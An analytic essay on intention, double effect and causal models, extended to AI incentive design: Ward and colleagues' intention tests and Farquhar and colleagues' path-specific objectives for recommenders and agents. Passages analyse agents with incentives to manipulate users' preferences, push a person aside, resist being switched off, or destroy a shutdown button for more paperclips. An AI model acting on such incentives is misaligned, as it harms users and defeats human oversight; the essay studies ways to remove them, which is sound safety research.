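Both methods fail when applied to one outcome at a time, but work when applied to minimal sets. Every benefit belongs to some pair that changes Alice's decision, and the newsletter belongs to no minimal set. The methods agree because, when benefits simply add up, removing one makes her keep her money if it is worth more than her net gain from giving, and guaranteeing it does so if it is worth at least that much.

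Removing a benefit and guaranteeing it give different results when benefits depend on each other. Suppose that Alice wants only to impress her friends, and that either a plaque or a newspaper notice would do it. Removing the notice changes nothing, because she would still give to get the plaque. Guaranteeing the notice whether or not she gives removes her whole reason to give. If she instead needs both, removing the notice makes the gift pointless, but guaranteeing it doesn't, because she still needs the plaque.

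In *Intention and Genocide*, the philosopher Frances Kamm (2025) handles mixed reasons without using sets. She asks whether the absence of an outcome would give the agent *some* reason not to act or to switch to another action, even if other reasons would outweigh it. Losing the tax deduction would give Alice some reason to keep her money, so she intends to get the deduction. Kamm wants to show that a military aim doesn't exclude a genocidal one. If a state attacks one target rather than another of at least equal military value because the attack will help destroy an ethnic group, the state intends that destruction, whatever else it intends. The test is hard to apply because an observer can usually see only what a state does, not the reasons that were outweighed, unless records of its decisions survive.

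### Acting because of an effect

Kamm also argues that the test counts some effects as intended when they are not. A bomber wants to destroy a military facility, and the raid will kill civilians. Their community will be too deep in mourning to rebuild the facility quickly. Without the deaths, it would be rebuilt so soon that bombing it would be pointless. The bomber would call off the raid if he learned that nobody would die, so the test implies that he intends the deaths. Kamm thinks he acts *because* people will die but not *in order that* they die. Similarly, someone may go on living only because she won't be in pain, but she does not go on living in order to avoid pain.

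Guaranteeing the deaths does not avoid the problem. If the civilians were going to die anyway, the bomber would still fly, because the facility would still be standing. He has no reason to fly if both the deaths and the destruction of the facility are guaranteed, but guaranteeing only one of them does not remove his reason. The two outcomes therefore form a minimal set, so Ward and colleagues' definition also implies that he intends the deaths.

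To separate the two kinds of reason, Kamm also asks whether the bomber, if he found after the raid that the civilians had survived, would do something further to kill them if it were easy, safe and undetectable. On this test, if he would not, he did not intend their deaths. The test is plausible, but it concerns a second decision, and a bomber who did intend to kill may lose his nerve before he tries again.

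*Intentions, motives and the doctrine of double effect* (2010) offers a stricter definition, also inspired by Kamm. An agent intends an effect only if it is the agent's end or the agent believes it is part of the causal sequence leading to that end. For this bomber, the answer depends on how his end is described. If his end is to destroy the facility, the deaths contribute nothing to it. If his end is to keep the facility out of action for the rest of the war, the deaths are part of the sequence. He wants both, and he seems to want the facility destroyed only so that it stays out of action.

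Kamm's distinction matters for the loop, a well-known trolley case in which the side track curves back to the main track. A diverted trolley would still reach the five people unless it hit a man on the loop and stopped. According to *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect* (2008), Kamm holds that diverting the trolley removes one threat to the five and creates a new one, the trolley coming at them from another direction. In her view, someone who would divert the trolley only if it would hit the man need not intend to hit him. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' model implies that this person does intend to hit him, because the plan fails without the collision, but does not intend to kill him, because the trolley would stop even if he survived.

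### Near-certain side effects

The Law Commission of England and Wales describes a man who puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. He has no wish to kill the passengers but knows that they are virtually certain to die if the bomb explodes. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, shows that he does not intend their deaths under either Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition or that of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues. The law can still hold him responsible through oblique intent, which covers side effects that a person knows to be virtually certain.

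Ashton adds this to both accounts. Suppose that an agent does *a*, intending some result. The agent obliquely intends a side effect if either of these probabilities exceeds a threshold C, chosen between 0 and 1:

```
P(side effect, given a)
P(side effect, given a and the intended result)
```

The second probability covers cases where the bomb is unreliable. If the bomb has only a 1.5% chance of going off, the passengers will probably live. But the owner gets his payout only if the bomb explodes and kills them, so he obliquely intends their deaths however high the threshold is.

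Neither probability involves the agent's utility, so a court could apply this part of the definition without knowing what the defendant wanted. It also covers a very wide range of outcomes. In Ashton's example, the owner would otherwise have gone shopping, so under the definition he obliquely intends not to go shopping.

For double effect, oblique intent amounts to the criterion of causal inevitability with a threshold added, so it treats the tactical bomber and the surgeon who removes a cancerous womb the same as the craniotomy surgeon. Ashton defines oblique intent separately from direct intention and does not offer it as a replacement. He relies on double effect, or the legal defence of necessity, to excuse a surgeon who causes great harm in a life-saving operation.

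### Finding intentions in behaviour

These definitions require knowing the agent's utilities and beliefs, so Ward and colleagues give a second definition that uses only behaviour. An observer guarantees an outcome in the real environment and checks whether the agent changes its policy. They prove that this agrees with their first definition if the agent maximizes expected utility after every possible intervention and follows a given policy only when that policy earns strictly more than the alternative.

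Ward and colleagues apply their test to CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs through obstacles to collect a coin. In the usual training levels, the coin is always at the far right. When researchers placed the coin directly in front of an agent trained on those levels, the agent still ran to the right-hand end. Being guaranteed the coin did not change the agent's behavior, so getting the coin was not, by itself, its reason for running right. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course, so by this test it intended to get the coin. Ward and colleagues have also tried the method on GPT-4.

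Compagno (2024), in *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models*, prefers to block outcomes. If people might exercise to get fit or to win medals, one can bar some of them from competitions and see whether they exercise less. This works well when the rival explanations lie on separate branches of the causal diagram, but it is harder when one effect leads to another. Compagno assumes that exercise makes people fit by making them lose weight, so one cannot prevent the weight loss without preventing the fitness. He would instead block the fitness with a strict no-protein diet and see whether people who are still losing weight stop exercising.

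We can hardly ever run this kind of test in the cases that cause the closeness problem. To find out from a surgeon's behaviour whether she intends the child's death, we would have to let her crush its skull while we somehow kept the child alive. We can't do that, though she can tell us what she would do in that situation.

Some artificial agents may also lack the beliefs that the tests require. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) starts from R. A. Duff's legal definition, under which someone intends a result if they want it, believe that their action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. The paper concerns agents that learn which actions earn reward without learning a model of their surroundings. Training makes such an agent more likely to repeat actions that have led to reward. This looks like acting on a belief, but the paper concedes that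 this may stretch the meaning of "belief" too far.

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) reports that researchers still have no agreed formal definition of intention. It measures intention by degree, using the highest and lowest probabilities with which an agent could reach a goal. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) keeps Ward and colleagues' definition but applies it to an algorithm's design instead of its choices. An outcome is intentional if causing it is the reason for the algorithm's structure. The test then depends on what the designers intended, and they can redescribe their aims as easily as a bomber can.

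### The variables come first

All of these tests start from a list of variables chosen in advance, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use the loop case to show how much the result depends on that list. In one model, separate variables represent whether the trolley hits the man, whether he dies, and whether the trolley stops. The collision causes both the death and the stopping, so a person who diverts the trolley intends to hit the man but not to kill him. If the model instead leaves out the collision and has the death itself stop the trolley, the same person pulling the same lever intends to kill him.

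They accept that intention is "very much model dependent" and suggest that the smaller model suits someone who cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him. This turns Bennett's test of what the plain man finds inconceivable into a rule for choosing variables. The rule has the same weakness as the test, because people differ in what they can imagine.

Adding a variable can even change the verdict on another variable already in the model. Suppose studying is worth −1 to a student, the good grades it brings are worth 10, and the job those grades will get her is worth another 10. If she were guaranteed the grades, she would also be sure of the job and would not study. The grades alone form a minimal set, and the job belongs to none, so she does not intend to get the job. Now suppose we add a variable for her sense of accomplishment, which the grades cause and which is what she values about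 them. Guaranteeing only the accomplishment or only the job would not stop her studying, but guaranteeing both would, so the two form a minimal set and she does intend to get the job.

Ward and colleagues use the agent's own model of the world, which settles some cases. In one, a different Louis is on his way to murder his uncle when he loses control of his car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis's model has separate variables for the two men, so he does not intend to kill the pedestrian. This settles the case only because Louis does not know that the pedestrian is his uncle. The craniotomy surgeon knows that crushing the skull will kill the child, and she can think of the injury and the death separately or together. Ward and colleagues' inequality implies that she does not intend the death if her model has a variable for each, and that she does if a single variable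 covers both.

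## One bombing raid modelled with different variables

Suppose the enemy will surrender if the civilians in a certain town appear to be dead. A terror bomber can bomb the town or stand down, as in the usual case, but can also stage the deaths with actors and film effects. Suppose also that surrender is worth 10 to the bomber, and that bombing subtracts 1 from that value and staging subtracts 3. Bombing is then worth 9, staging 7 and standing down 0, so the bomber chooses to bomb the town.

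Staging represents the special effects and holograms that Fischer and colleagues and Delaney mention. The agent doesn't choose it in this example because it costs too much. If staging cost less than 1, the agent would stage the deaths even without any restriction.

Suppose someone wants to stop the bombing by holding a variable fixed in the agent's calculation, and doesn't object to staging. The obvious variable to hold fixed is death.

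### The chain model

In the simplest model, the deaths produce the appearance of death:

```
bombing → death → appearance → surrender
staging → appearance
```

Each variable after the action is 1 if the thing happens and 0 if it does not:

```
death      = 1 if the agent bombs, otherwise 0
appearance = 1 if death = 1 or the agent stages, otherwise 0
surrender  = appearance
utility    = 10 × surrender − cost of the action
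```

Holding death at "none" replaces the first line with "death = 0" and leaves the other three unchanged. Bombing still carries a penalty of 1 but no longer leads to surrender, so it is worth −1. Staging is still worth 7, so the agent chooses it. The civilians live, the enemy surrenders, and the agent gets only 2 less than it would without the restriction.

The result does not depend much on how much utility is deducted for staging. For any deduction between 1 and 10, the agent bombs without the restriction and stages with it. Above 10, the restricted agent stands down. The deductions also give every model in this example an open path from action to utility, since an action affects utility through its deduction whatever else one holds fixed.

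The value chosen for death matters more. With death held at "dead", bombing is worth 9, staging 7 and standing down 10, because the agent calculates that the enemy will see dead civilians whatever the agent does. The agent therefore stands down, expecting the enemy to surrender, but the enemy does not.

The same calculation also gives the guarantee test, under which an agent intends an outcome if some alternative would be at least as good if that outcome were guaranteed. Standing down with the deaths guaranteed is worth 10, which is more than 9, so in the chain model the agent intends the deaths. It intends the appearance and the surrender for the same reason. Ward and colleagues give an everyday example of a chain, in which a robot has to fetch coffee. The robot intends to get the beans, work the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off first, because it could skip any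 of these steps that was guaranteed to happen anyway.

### The fork model

The other model adds a variable for the civilians' injuries, which cause both the deaths and the appearance:

```
bombing  → injuries → appearance → surrender
injuries → death
staging  → appearance
```

Here "injuries" means whatever the bombs do to people's bodies that makes them look dead. Holding death at "none" now makes no difference to the decision, because the bombs still injure people, the injured still look dead, and bombing is still worth 9. The agent therefore bombs and the civilians die, even though the calculation assumes no deaths.

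| Model | Held fixed | Bombing | Staging | Standing down | The agent… |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | Nothing | 9 | 7 | 0 | bombs |
| Chain | Death at "none" | −1 | 7 | 0 | stages |
| Fork | Death at "none" | 9 | 7 | 0 | bombs |
| Fork | Injuries at "none" | −1 | 7 | 0 | stages |
| Fork | Appearance at "alive" | −1 | −3 | 0 | stands down |

The guarantee test also gives a different result. If the civilians' deaths were guaranteed but nobody had injured them, the civilians would not look dead in this model. Standing down would then be worth 0 and staging 7, both less than the 9 from bombing, so the agent does not intend the deaths. Guaranteeing the injuries would make standing down worth 10, so the agent does intend those.

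The two models give the same outcome for each of the agent's options. In both, bombing kills the civilians and ends the war, staging ends the war without killing anyone, and standing down does neither. Observing the results of raids, however many, therefore could not show which model is right. The models give different outcomes only in situations where something separates the deaths from the injuries.

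### The arrow into "appearance"

We can compare the models directly if we add the injuries to the chain, so that it runs from bombing to injuries to death to appearance. Both models then have the same variables and differ only in the arrow to "appearance", which starts at "death" in the chain and at "injuries" in the fork.

Philosophers who disagree about seeming deaths disagree about where this arrow starts. Delaney starts it at death, while Bennett starts it at the inoperative state of the bodies, as does the "sophisticated" terror bomber in *Byproducts, Side-Effects, and the Law of War* (2023). In McMahan's flame-thrower case, a similar arrow starts either at the attacker's burns or at his death.

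Two imaginary interventions bear on where the arrow starts. In the first, doctors secretly keep all the injured alive, unconscious and motionless, until the war is over. The enemy sees the same scene and surrenders, so death adds nothing once the injuries are in place, which favours the fork. In the second, there is no raid, and a gas leak kills everyone in the town without leaving a mark. They still look dead, with no bomb injuries to explain it, which favours an arrow from death.

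Perhaps both arrows belong in the model, so that either death or injuries is enough to produce the appearance. If the deaths were guaranteed, standing down would be worth 10, so the guarantee test implies that the agent intends them. But with death held at "none", the injuries still produce the appearance, bombing is still worth 9, and the agent still bombs. Anyone who used the guarantee test to choose which variable to hold fixed could therefore choose death and fail to stop the raid. Holding injuries at "none" would stop it, because in this model a raid that injures nobody also kills nobody.

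Bennett and Delaney disagree partly because they use the word "death" for different variables. Bennett's variable includes staying dead after the war. That part comes after the surrender, so it cannot have caused it, and no arrow can run from it to "appearance". Delaney's variable is the state the killing leaves people in on the day, which the enemy can see. Each may be right about his own variable.

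FitzPatrick holds that being hit by lethal bombs constitutes being killed and does not merely cause it. On that view, the injuries and the death should be a single variable, "fatally injured", which leads to the appearance. This turns the fork back into a chain. Holding this variable at "no" makes the agent stage, so the guarantee test implies that the agent intends it.

Delaney doubts that we can rely on constitution here, because he thinks that whether we call the link between a crushed skull and a death causal or constitutive is a matter of stipulation. If he is right, the choice between a model in which the restriction saves the town and one in which it does not is also a matter of stipulation, unless some further rule determines which variables a legitimate model may contain.

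### Too fine and too coarse

Merging variables can go too far. Suppose the modeller uses a single variable for the civilians' condition, with the values "unharmed", "staged" and "dead":

```
action → civilians' condition → surrender
```

The enemy surrenders if the condition is "staged" or "dead". Holding it at "unharmed" makes bombing worth −1, staging −3 and standing down 0. No action can now bring about the surrender in the calculation, so the agent compares only the burden of carrying out each action and stands down. Nobody dies, but staging the deaths would have ended the war without killing anyone.

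The fork and the merged model therefore go wrong in opposite directions:

- A held-fixed variable is **too fine** if it leaves out the part of the harm that the agent uses. Death in the fork model is too fine, because the agent can still profit from the injuries that kill people.
- A held-fixed variable is **too coarse** if it takes in something harmless that the agent could have used instead. The civilians' condition in the merged model is too coarse, because it covers actors lying in the street.

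Both labels depend on a judgment about which actions are acceptable. Someone who thought it wrong to deceive an enemy about civilian deaths would not regard the merged model as a mistake. The numbers show how each variable changes the agent's choice, but not which choice is right.

A variable can also be suitable for judging the bomber's intentions but unsuitable to hold fixed. In the merged model, guaranteeing the value "dead" makes standing down worth 10, so the agent intends the civilians to be dead, which is the verdict traditional defenders of double effect want. But holding the merged variable fixed rules out the best harmless plan.

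One repair is to change the rule that determines the variable instead of giving it a constant value. Ward and colleagues allow such interventions. In their content recommender example, they model a user who is not tempted by addictive content by replacing the rule for when he watches, so that he watches only what matches his preferences. In the merged model, one could likewise calculate as if bombing left the civilians unharmed while staging worked as usual. Bombing is then worth −1 and staging 7, so the agent chooses staging.

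But the modeller has to choose what to put in place of "dead", and choosing "staged" would make bombing worth 9 again. The repair is also possible only because the merged variable has separate values for "staged" and "dead". If its only values were "looks dead" and "looks alive", it would not distinguish the harmless plan from the raid.

### The craniotomy and the hysterectomy

Changing the variables in the bombing example changed the verdict. For the two operations that traditional moralists treat differently, the most natural diagrams do not differ at all:

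```
Craniotomy:    operation     → skull crushed → head fits → mother lives
               skull crushed → child dies

Hysterectomy:  operation     → womb removed → cancer stops → mother lives
               womb removed  → child dies
```

The models of the craniotomy and the hysterectomy are both forks, and changing the labels turns one into the other. If the mother's life has a utility of 10 and the operation itself has a utility of −1, operating is worth 9 overall in both cases. It is still worth 9 with the child's death held at "no", but −1 with the skull held at "intact" or the womb held at "in place". A test that uses only the arrows, equations and utilities must give the same answer for both operations, because these inputs are the same. This applies to the guarantee test, to Bennett's question about what the surgeon would do if she expected the child to live, and to any other test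 that ignores what the labels mean.

Aulisio (2008), in *Histerectomías, craneotomías y casuística*, reaches a similar result without diagrams. He compares the operations using Aquinas's, Donald Davidson's and Alvin Goldman's theories of action, and finds that none shows a difference in what the two surgeons intend. Neither surgeon's plan would fail if the child survived. The identical diagrams are compatible with both surgeons intending the death or with neither intending it, but they do not support the traditional view that only the craniotomy surgeon intends it.

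Aulisio goes through the remaining differences between the craniotomy and the hysterectomy to explain why the tradition distinguishes them. The child's position causes the danger only in the craniotomy. But that ought to make the craniotomy easier to justify, as a kind of defence, and the same moralists let surgeons remove part of a fallopian tube when an embryo lodged there is the source of the danger. The hysterectomy removes the womb as well as the child, but this makes it worse, because it also leaves the woman sterile. Only in the craniotomy do the instruments touch the child, but if that were what mattered, a surgeon with a good enough reason could perform any abortion that avoided contact.

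This leaves the order of events. Aulisio traces a rule about order to seventeenth-century theologians at Salamanca, who required the good effect to follow from the cause at least as immediately as the bad effect, or to come before it. He thinks later moralists pictured the craniotomy roughly like this:

```
skull crushed → child dies → obstruction reduced → mother lives
```

In the hysterectomy, by contrast, removing the womb has two effects, and neither causes the other. If these diagrams are right, the hysterectomy has the structure of a fork and the other operation that of a chain, so a test based only on the diagram can distinguish them after all.

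Aulisio's reconstruction is convincing as history, but a causal diagram should not include its arrow from "child dies" to "obstruction reduced". Suppose we intervene so that the surgeon crushes and empties the skull but the child somehow lives. The head would be just as small and would pass just as easily. Aulisio makes the same point when he says that the child's survival would not frustrate the plan. The death may come before the delivery, but it does not help cause it. The traditional picture lists events in the order they happen, whereas an arrow in a causal diagram has to represent an influence.

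A defender could keep the rule about order and drop the chain. The *New Catholic Encyclopedia*, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes this order as one of causes, not necessarily of time. Counting arrows to measure that order gives the same result for both operations in the diagrams above, with the child's death one arrow from the fork and the mother's survival two. The count also depends on how many steps the modeller draws. Adding a variable for the child's loss of blood supply would lengthen the path to death in the hysterectomy, and adding one for brain damage would lengthen it in the craniotomy.

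A more promising way to separate the operations is to add a variable for whether the child is injured. In the craniotomy, the injury comes before the fork, because crushing the skull lets the head through. In the hysterectomy, it lies on the side branch, between the removal of the womb and the child's death. Holding the injury at "none" makes the craniotomy worth −1 and leaves the hysterectomy at 9, which agrees with the traditional verdicts.

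This works in the same way as holding injuries fixed in the fork model of the raid, and it fits Cavanaugh's proposal to object to the planned injury instead of the death. The death is still on a side branch in both operations. Someone also had to decide to include a variable for the child's injuries and to hold it fixed. No arrow in either diagram requires that decision, though it may well be sensible.

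### The enemy who watches screens

In Johnston's case, holding injuries fixed does not help either. The enemy commander sees only screens that register nuclear explosions over civilian targets, and he surrenders when they do:

```
bombing    → detonation → signal → surrender
detonation → death
staging    → signal
```

Staging now means feeding a false signal to the screens, which again subtracts 3 from the payoff. With death held at "none", bombing is worth 9. Adding a variable for injuries between the detonation and the deaths, and holding it at "none" as well, makes no difference because nobody in the fortress can see a body. Holding the signal at "none" stops the bombing but rules out too much, because it also makes the false signal useless and the agent does nothing.

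Delaney reports, apparently without endorsing it, a principle that Gilbert Harman proposed to him for this case. If someone does a thing to make it appear that something is so, and foresees that the thing will also make it so, we should take them to intend that it be so. For the raid with the staging option, this gives the answers that a defender of double effect wants. The agent who kills people to make them look dead is condemned, but the agent who only stages their deaths is not. The principle does not apply to the tactical bomber, because he is not trying to make anything appear to be so.

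Delaney rejects the principle. He argues that the deaths do nothing to bring about the surrender, so counting them as intended abandons the ordinary idea of a means. He also objects to altering the concept of intention just to get a better verdict. What the principle implies also depends on exactly what the attackers want the commander to believe. It implies that they intend the deaths if they want him to believe that civilians are dead, but only that they intend the explosions if they want him to believe only that bombs have gone off over civilian targets.

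Detonation is the only variable in this model that, when held fixed, stops the bombing and leaves the harmless alternative open. With detonation held at "none", bombing is worth −1 and the false signal 7, so the agent sends the false signal. But the tactical bomber also needs his bombs to go off. If destroying the factory is worth 10 to him and flying the raid subtracts 1, holding deaths fixed leaves the raid worth 9. Holding detonation fixed, which is right for Johnston's attackers, is too coarse for him because it makes the raid worth −1 and keeps him on the ground.

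This was inevitable because the two raids have the same diagram. So do several other cases, including one of Delaney's in which an FBI agent has to bring down a building that houses a terrorist cell. A hostage wearing a belt of explosives stands under the main support column, and the agent shoots at the explosives. In every row of the table, the first effect also causes a death, which has no further effects.

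| Case | First effect | How it helps | Should the death count as intended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terror raid, fork model | People are injured | They look dead | Yes |
| Johnston's attackers | A bomb explodes | Screens register it | Yes |
| FBI agent | A belt of explosives blows up | The building collapses | Yes |
| Craniotomy | A skull is crushed | The head fits | Yes |
| Tactical raid | A bomb explodes | A factory burns | No |
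| Hysterectomy | A womb is removed | The cancer stops | No |

The last column gives Delaney's 2006 verdicts for Johnston's attackers and the FBI agent, and the traditional ones for the rest. The arrows alone do not give these verdicts. For the two raids with exploding bombs, one could try a narrower variable, such as "a bomb explodes over a place chosen because civilians live there". Holding that at "no" would stop Johnston's attackers but not the tactical bomber. But to give the variable a value, one would already have to know why the attackers chose the place, which is what a test of intention is supposed to establish.

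## Holding a variable fixed in an agent's objective

The arrows do not determine which variable to hold fixed, so in the framework that Farquhar and colleagues propose, the designers of an artificial agent choose it. They decide which part of the agent's surroundings it should not use as a means, without having to work out what the agent intends. They then train it on a path-specific objective, which counts only the effects of an action that travel along permitted paths.

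### Delicate and robust state

The framework divides the environment's state into a delicate part, Z, and a robust part, S. Z should contain whatever is both subtle, meaning hard to specify a reward for, and manipulable, meaning that deliberate attempts to influence it can easily do harm.

Farquhar and colleagues list several reasons a state may be subtle. It may be unethical to rank its values, as with people's political views, or the designers may not trust themselves to describe the ranking. An agent that can alter the mechanism that determines its reward may avoid any penalty for doing so. The law may forbid rewarding an agent for influencing something, such as a market price. Designers may also want to keep roles separate, as when judges apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences.

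Leaving the delicate state out of the reward does not necessarily remove the agent's incentive to change it. A recommender rewarded only for clicks can earn more by changing people's opinions if their new opinions lead them to click more.

### The path criterion

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) defines which variables an agent has an incentive to control. Earlier definitions required only that the agent would benefit from being able to set the variable at will. On that definition, a chess program always has an incentive to control whether its opponent resigns immediately, even if it has no way to make that happen. The paper therefore also requires that the agent's decision be able to influence the variable. A later version of the work, *Agent Incentives* (2021), calls an incentive that meets both conditions an instrumental control incentive.

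Let X_a be the value that a variable X would have if the agent chose action *a*. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy π*, there is some situation and some alternative action *a* for which

```
E_π*[U with X set to X_a]  ≠  E_π*[U]
```

On both sides, the agent does what π* recommends. On the left, X alone takes the value that the other action would have given it. If this changes the expected utility, some of what the agent gains or loses by its choice comes through X.

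A causal diagram allows an incentive to control a variable X exactly when it has a directed path from the action through X to the utility. Ward and colleagues prove the same path condition for intention. Suppose a lecturer is deciding whether to put a lecture online and cares only about her students' test results. She may have an incentive to control attendance, because her decision affects attendance, which affects the results. She has no incentive to control student illness, which affects the results but does not depend on her decision.

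Designers can therefore remove the incentive by cutting every path that runs through the delicate state. They usually can't cut these paths in the world, because what people read influences their opinions, so a path-specific objective cuts them in the calculation instead.

### Scoring an action against a default

For each decision, the calculation has these steps:

1. Divide the state into Z and S.
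2. Choose a default action ā, and assume some policy π for the agent's later decisions.
3. Work out Z_ā, the values the delicate state would take if the agent did ā.
4. For each action *a* that the agent might take, calculate the utility of doing *a* with the delicate state set to Z_ā.
5. Take the action with the highest expected score.

In symbols, the score is

```
U_(π, Z_ā, a)(ε)
```

where ε stands for the chance events, which are the same for *a* and for the default. Strictly, the path-specific effect is this quantity minus the utility of the default action. The subtraction takes the same amount from every action, so it does not change their ranking.

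Koen Holtman gives an example in a comment on *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman 2021), a critique of an earlier version of the method. A website suggests five posts in turn, and the reader leaves as soon as a suggestion fails to interest them. The reader has a 50% chance of clicking on a post about cats and a 40% chance of clicking on a first post about pandas. But reading about pandas changes their opinion of them, and they then click on every later panda post.

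| Posts suggested | Expected clicks | Expected clicks with opinion held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Five about cats | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Five about pandas | 2.00 | 0.66 |

A system that maximizes clicks suggests pandas. If it calculates the chance of a click with the reader's opinion held fixed at its original value, each panda post has only a 40% chance, so the system suggests cats.

When an agent makes several decisions, the objective removes the arrows into the later delicate states from both the agent's actions and the robust state. Otherwise the agent could gain by changing the robust state in a way that then changes the delicate state. The arrows from the delicate state Z to the robust state S remain, so the agent still takes account of how the delicate state affects everything else.

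Experiments can measure path-specific effects only within a single step. In the general model, the robust state after the first action influences later rewards both through permitted paths and through the delicate state. An experimenter would have to let that robust state change where it acts through the permitted paths, but prevent it from changing where it acts on the delicate state. Designers can do this in a simulation, but elsewhere they need further assumptions. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate the delicate state that would follow from the default.

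| Method | Value given to the delicate state | When it works |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | What would happen if a trusted default policy were acting | The designers can simulate the whole system |
| State baseline | What a chosen rule predicts from the present state | They know how the delicate state tends to change by itself |
| Fixed state | Its present or initial value | They can record it and expect it to change little |

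All three remove the incentive, provided the estimate does not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly. If the estimate follows the agent's actual policy, the objective becomes the ordinary one and the incentive returns.

### Earlier ways of ignoring an effect

Several earlier proposals hold a variable fixed, although not all of them were described that way. Two use the fixed-state method. One learns a model of a user's preferences, freezes it, and rewards a recommender according to the frozen model. The other uses an agent's current reward function to evaluate futures in which the agent has changed that function. Decoupled approval, in which a supervisor gives feedback on a different action from the one the agent took, amounts to a policy baseline that uses a separate random draw from the agent's own policy. Counterfactual reward functions are also policy baselines, with the reward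 function as the delicate state.

Jessica Taylor had stated the general idea in 2016, crediting it to Chris Olah. Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, considers an agent that chooses among actions with a probability distribution *d*. Its choice affects a channel, B, and an outcome, C. The value of switching to another distribution *d′* is

```
v_d(d′) = E[U(C)],  with B drawn as if the agent followed d
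                    and C drawn as if it followed d′, given that B
```

A distribution is optimal if no switch would improve on it. The default here is the agent's own behaviour, and this can have odd results. In Taylor's example, B is whether people press a shutdown button. The agent's utility is the number of paperclips it makes if they don't press it, and a reward for shutting down if they do.

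| Action | Is the button pressed? | Value with the button held at "not pressed" | Value with the button held at "pressed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | No | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Yes | 0 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips, which leads people to press the button | Yes | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button and make 9 paperclips | No | 9 | 0 |

No single action is optimal, because whichever action the agent takes, a different one would be better if the button stayed in the state that the first action leads to. The only solution is to randomize, shutting down with probability 1/2 and making 10 paperclips with probability 1/2. Each action is then worth 5 in the calculation but actually earns 0. If the agent shuts down, nobody has pressed the button and there are no paperclips. If it makes the paperclips, people press the button.

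Farquhar and colleagues require a default that does not depend on the policy the agent is learning. With "shut down at once" as the default, the calculation holds the button at "not pressed", and the agent makes 10 paperclips. It has no reason to destroy the button, since it would then make only 9.

The choice of default also affects whether the agent can use evidence. A commenter on Taylor's post imagines that a coin toss determines whether someone will press the button, and that paperclips have value only if the button is pressed and staples only if it isn't. An agent that sees the coin and follows Taylor's rule ignores it, because the rule draws the state of the button separately from the toss, so the agent always makes whichever product is worth more. A policy baseline starts from the present situation, including the coin, so an agent using that baseline would make the product that will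 have value.

### Pushing someone off the path

Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in a small environment where an agent has to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1. The short path earns 10, but a person standing on it, beside a river, blocks the way. The agent can push the person into the river, which earns no reward itself but opens the short path.

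The delicate state is the person's position, either "path" or "river". An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short way. An agent trained with the position held at "path" takes the long way, because it calculates that the short way would stay blocked even after barging. To check this, the researchers calculated a corrected reward that subtracts 11 for barging. Neither agent was trained on this reward.

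| Agent | Average reward | Average corrected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, acting at random 10% of the time | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The third agent sometimes barged by accident, in roughly one run in twenty judging by the difference between its two averages. Once the person was in the river, the agent took the short way, because it calculated its next decision from the person's new position. Farquhar and colleagues think designers often want an agent that won't push anyone in to clear the path but will use a path that happens to be clear.

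The experiment uses one variable both for the harm to the person and for whether the person is in the way. Suppose, as an illustration, that a designer splits it:

```
barging → path clear → short way earns 10
barging → person in the water
```

This diagram is plausible, since a person who has been shoved off the path no longer blocks it, whether or not they land in the water. If "person in the water" is held at "no", barging still clears the path, so barging and then taking the short way is worth 10, and the agent barges again. If "path clear" is held at "no", barging gains nothing and the agent takes the long way. The original position variable doesn't allow a person to be both off the path and dry. Whether a model may separate the two depends on whether that combination is possible.

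Holding "path clear" fixed has a disadvantage of its own. Suppose the agent can also ask the person to step aside, and the person will agree. Asking delays the agent, which lowers its utility by 1.

| Held fixed | Barge, then short way | Ask, then short way | Long way | The agent… |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 9 | 1 | barges |
| Water at "no", if the shove clears the path | 10 | 9 | 1 | barges |
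| Water at "no", if only the fall clears the path | 0 | 9 | 1 | asks |
| Path clear at "no" | 0 | −1 | 1 | goes the long way |

The restriction that reliably stops the agent from barging also removes any reason for it to ask politely. Holding the person's position fixed, as in the original experiment, has the same effect, because a person who steps aside also changes position.

### A recommender and its users' tastes

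The other experiment uses a simulated content recommender with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. At each step, the simulation samples some users, picking loyal types more often, and the recommender chooses an article for each. A click earns the recommender a reward of 1 and makes that type of user more loyal. Users also become more interested in whatever the recommender shows them.

The recommenders are small neural networks that learn to predict clicks. Every 10 steps, the simulation replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. This selection can favour systems that make their users more predictable, even if no system plans to do so. Farquhar and colleagues therefore applied their objective to the score used for this selection, calculating it with users' preferences held fixed. They treated preferences as delicate and loyalty as robust, because they thought it wrong to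 try to influence people's preferences but fine to earn their loyalty with good service.

The simulation ran for 2,000 steps from each of 100 random starting points. All three methods of estimating the default slowed the drift in preferences compared with ordinary training, and the policy baseline slowed it slightly more than the others. Accuracy barely fell, loyalty drifted about as much as under ordinary training, and training took less than 15% longer.

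But users' preferences still drifted. Even random article recommendations changed them somewhat, because users came to like whatever they saw. An accurate system changed them faster because it showed people the same topic more often. The researchers also tried an earlier method, which moves each recommender to a different group of users at every step. This slowed learning, which reduced the drift at first, but it eventually made the systems more accurate, and preferences then drifted more.

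Because loyalty is left out of the delicate state, a recommender can still raise its score by attracting more users who are easy to predict. Holding preferences fixed only removes the incentive to make users easier to predict. The service could therefore end up with a narrower range of tastes among its users without any incentive to change an individual's tastes. Designers who object to that outcome would need to treat loyalty as delicate, which would also remove the recommender's incentive to provide good service.

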